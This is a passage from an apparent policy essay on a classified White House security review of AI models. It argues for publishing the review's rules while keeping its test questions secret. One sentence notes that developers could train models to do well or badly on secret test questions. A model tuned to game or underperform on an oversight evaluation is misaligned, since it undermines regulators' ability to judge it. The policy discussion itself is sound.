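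The June order gives officials no formal power to punish opinions. Its test concerns hacking, participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out licensing. No public example exists of officials holding up a model because of its politics, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one because the test is classified. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written to Trump on 9 September, praised his efforts on AI but complained that the framework for reviewing models was also confidential and asked him to publish it.

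Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on them and attackers could learn from them. But the White House could publish the rules of the review without revealing anything useful to a hacker, including what reviewers may consider, how long they have, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it. If officials then delayed a model because of its opinions, the developer could point to the rule they had broken. Lutnick complained in 2025 that his predecessors had used national security to hide censorship, and a secret review makes it difficult for his department to show that it isn't doing the same.
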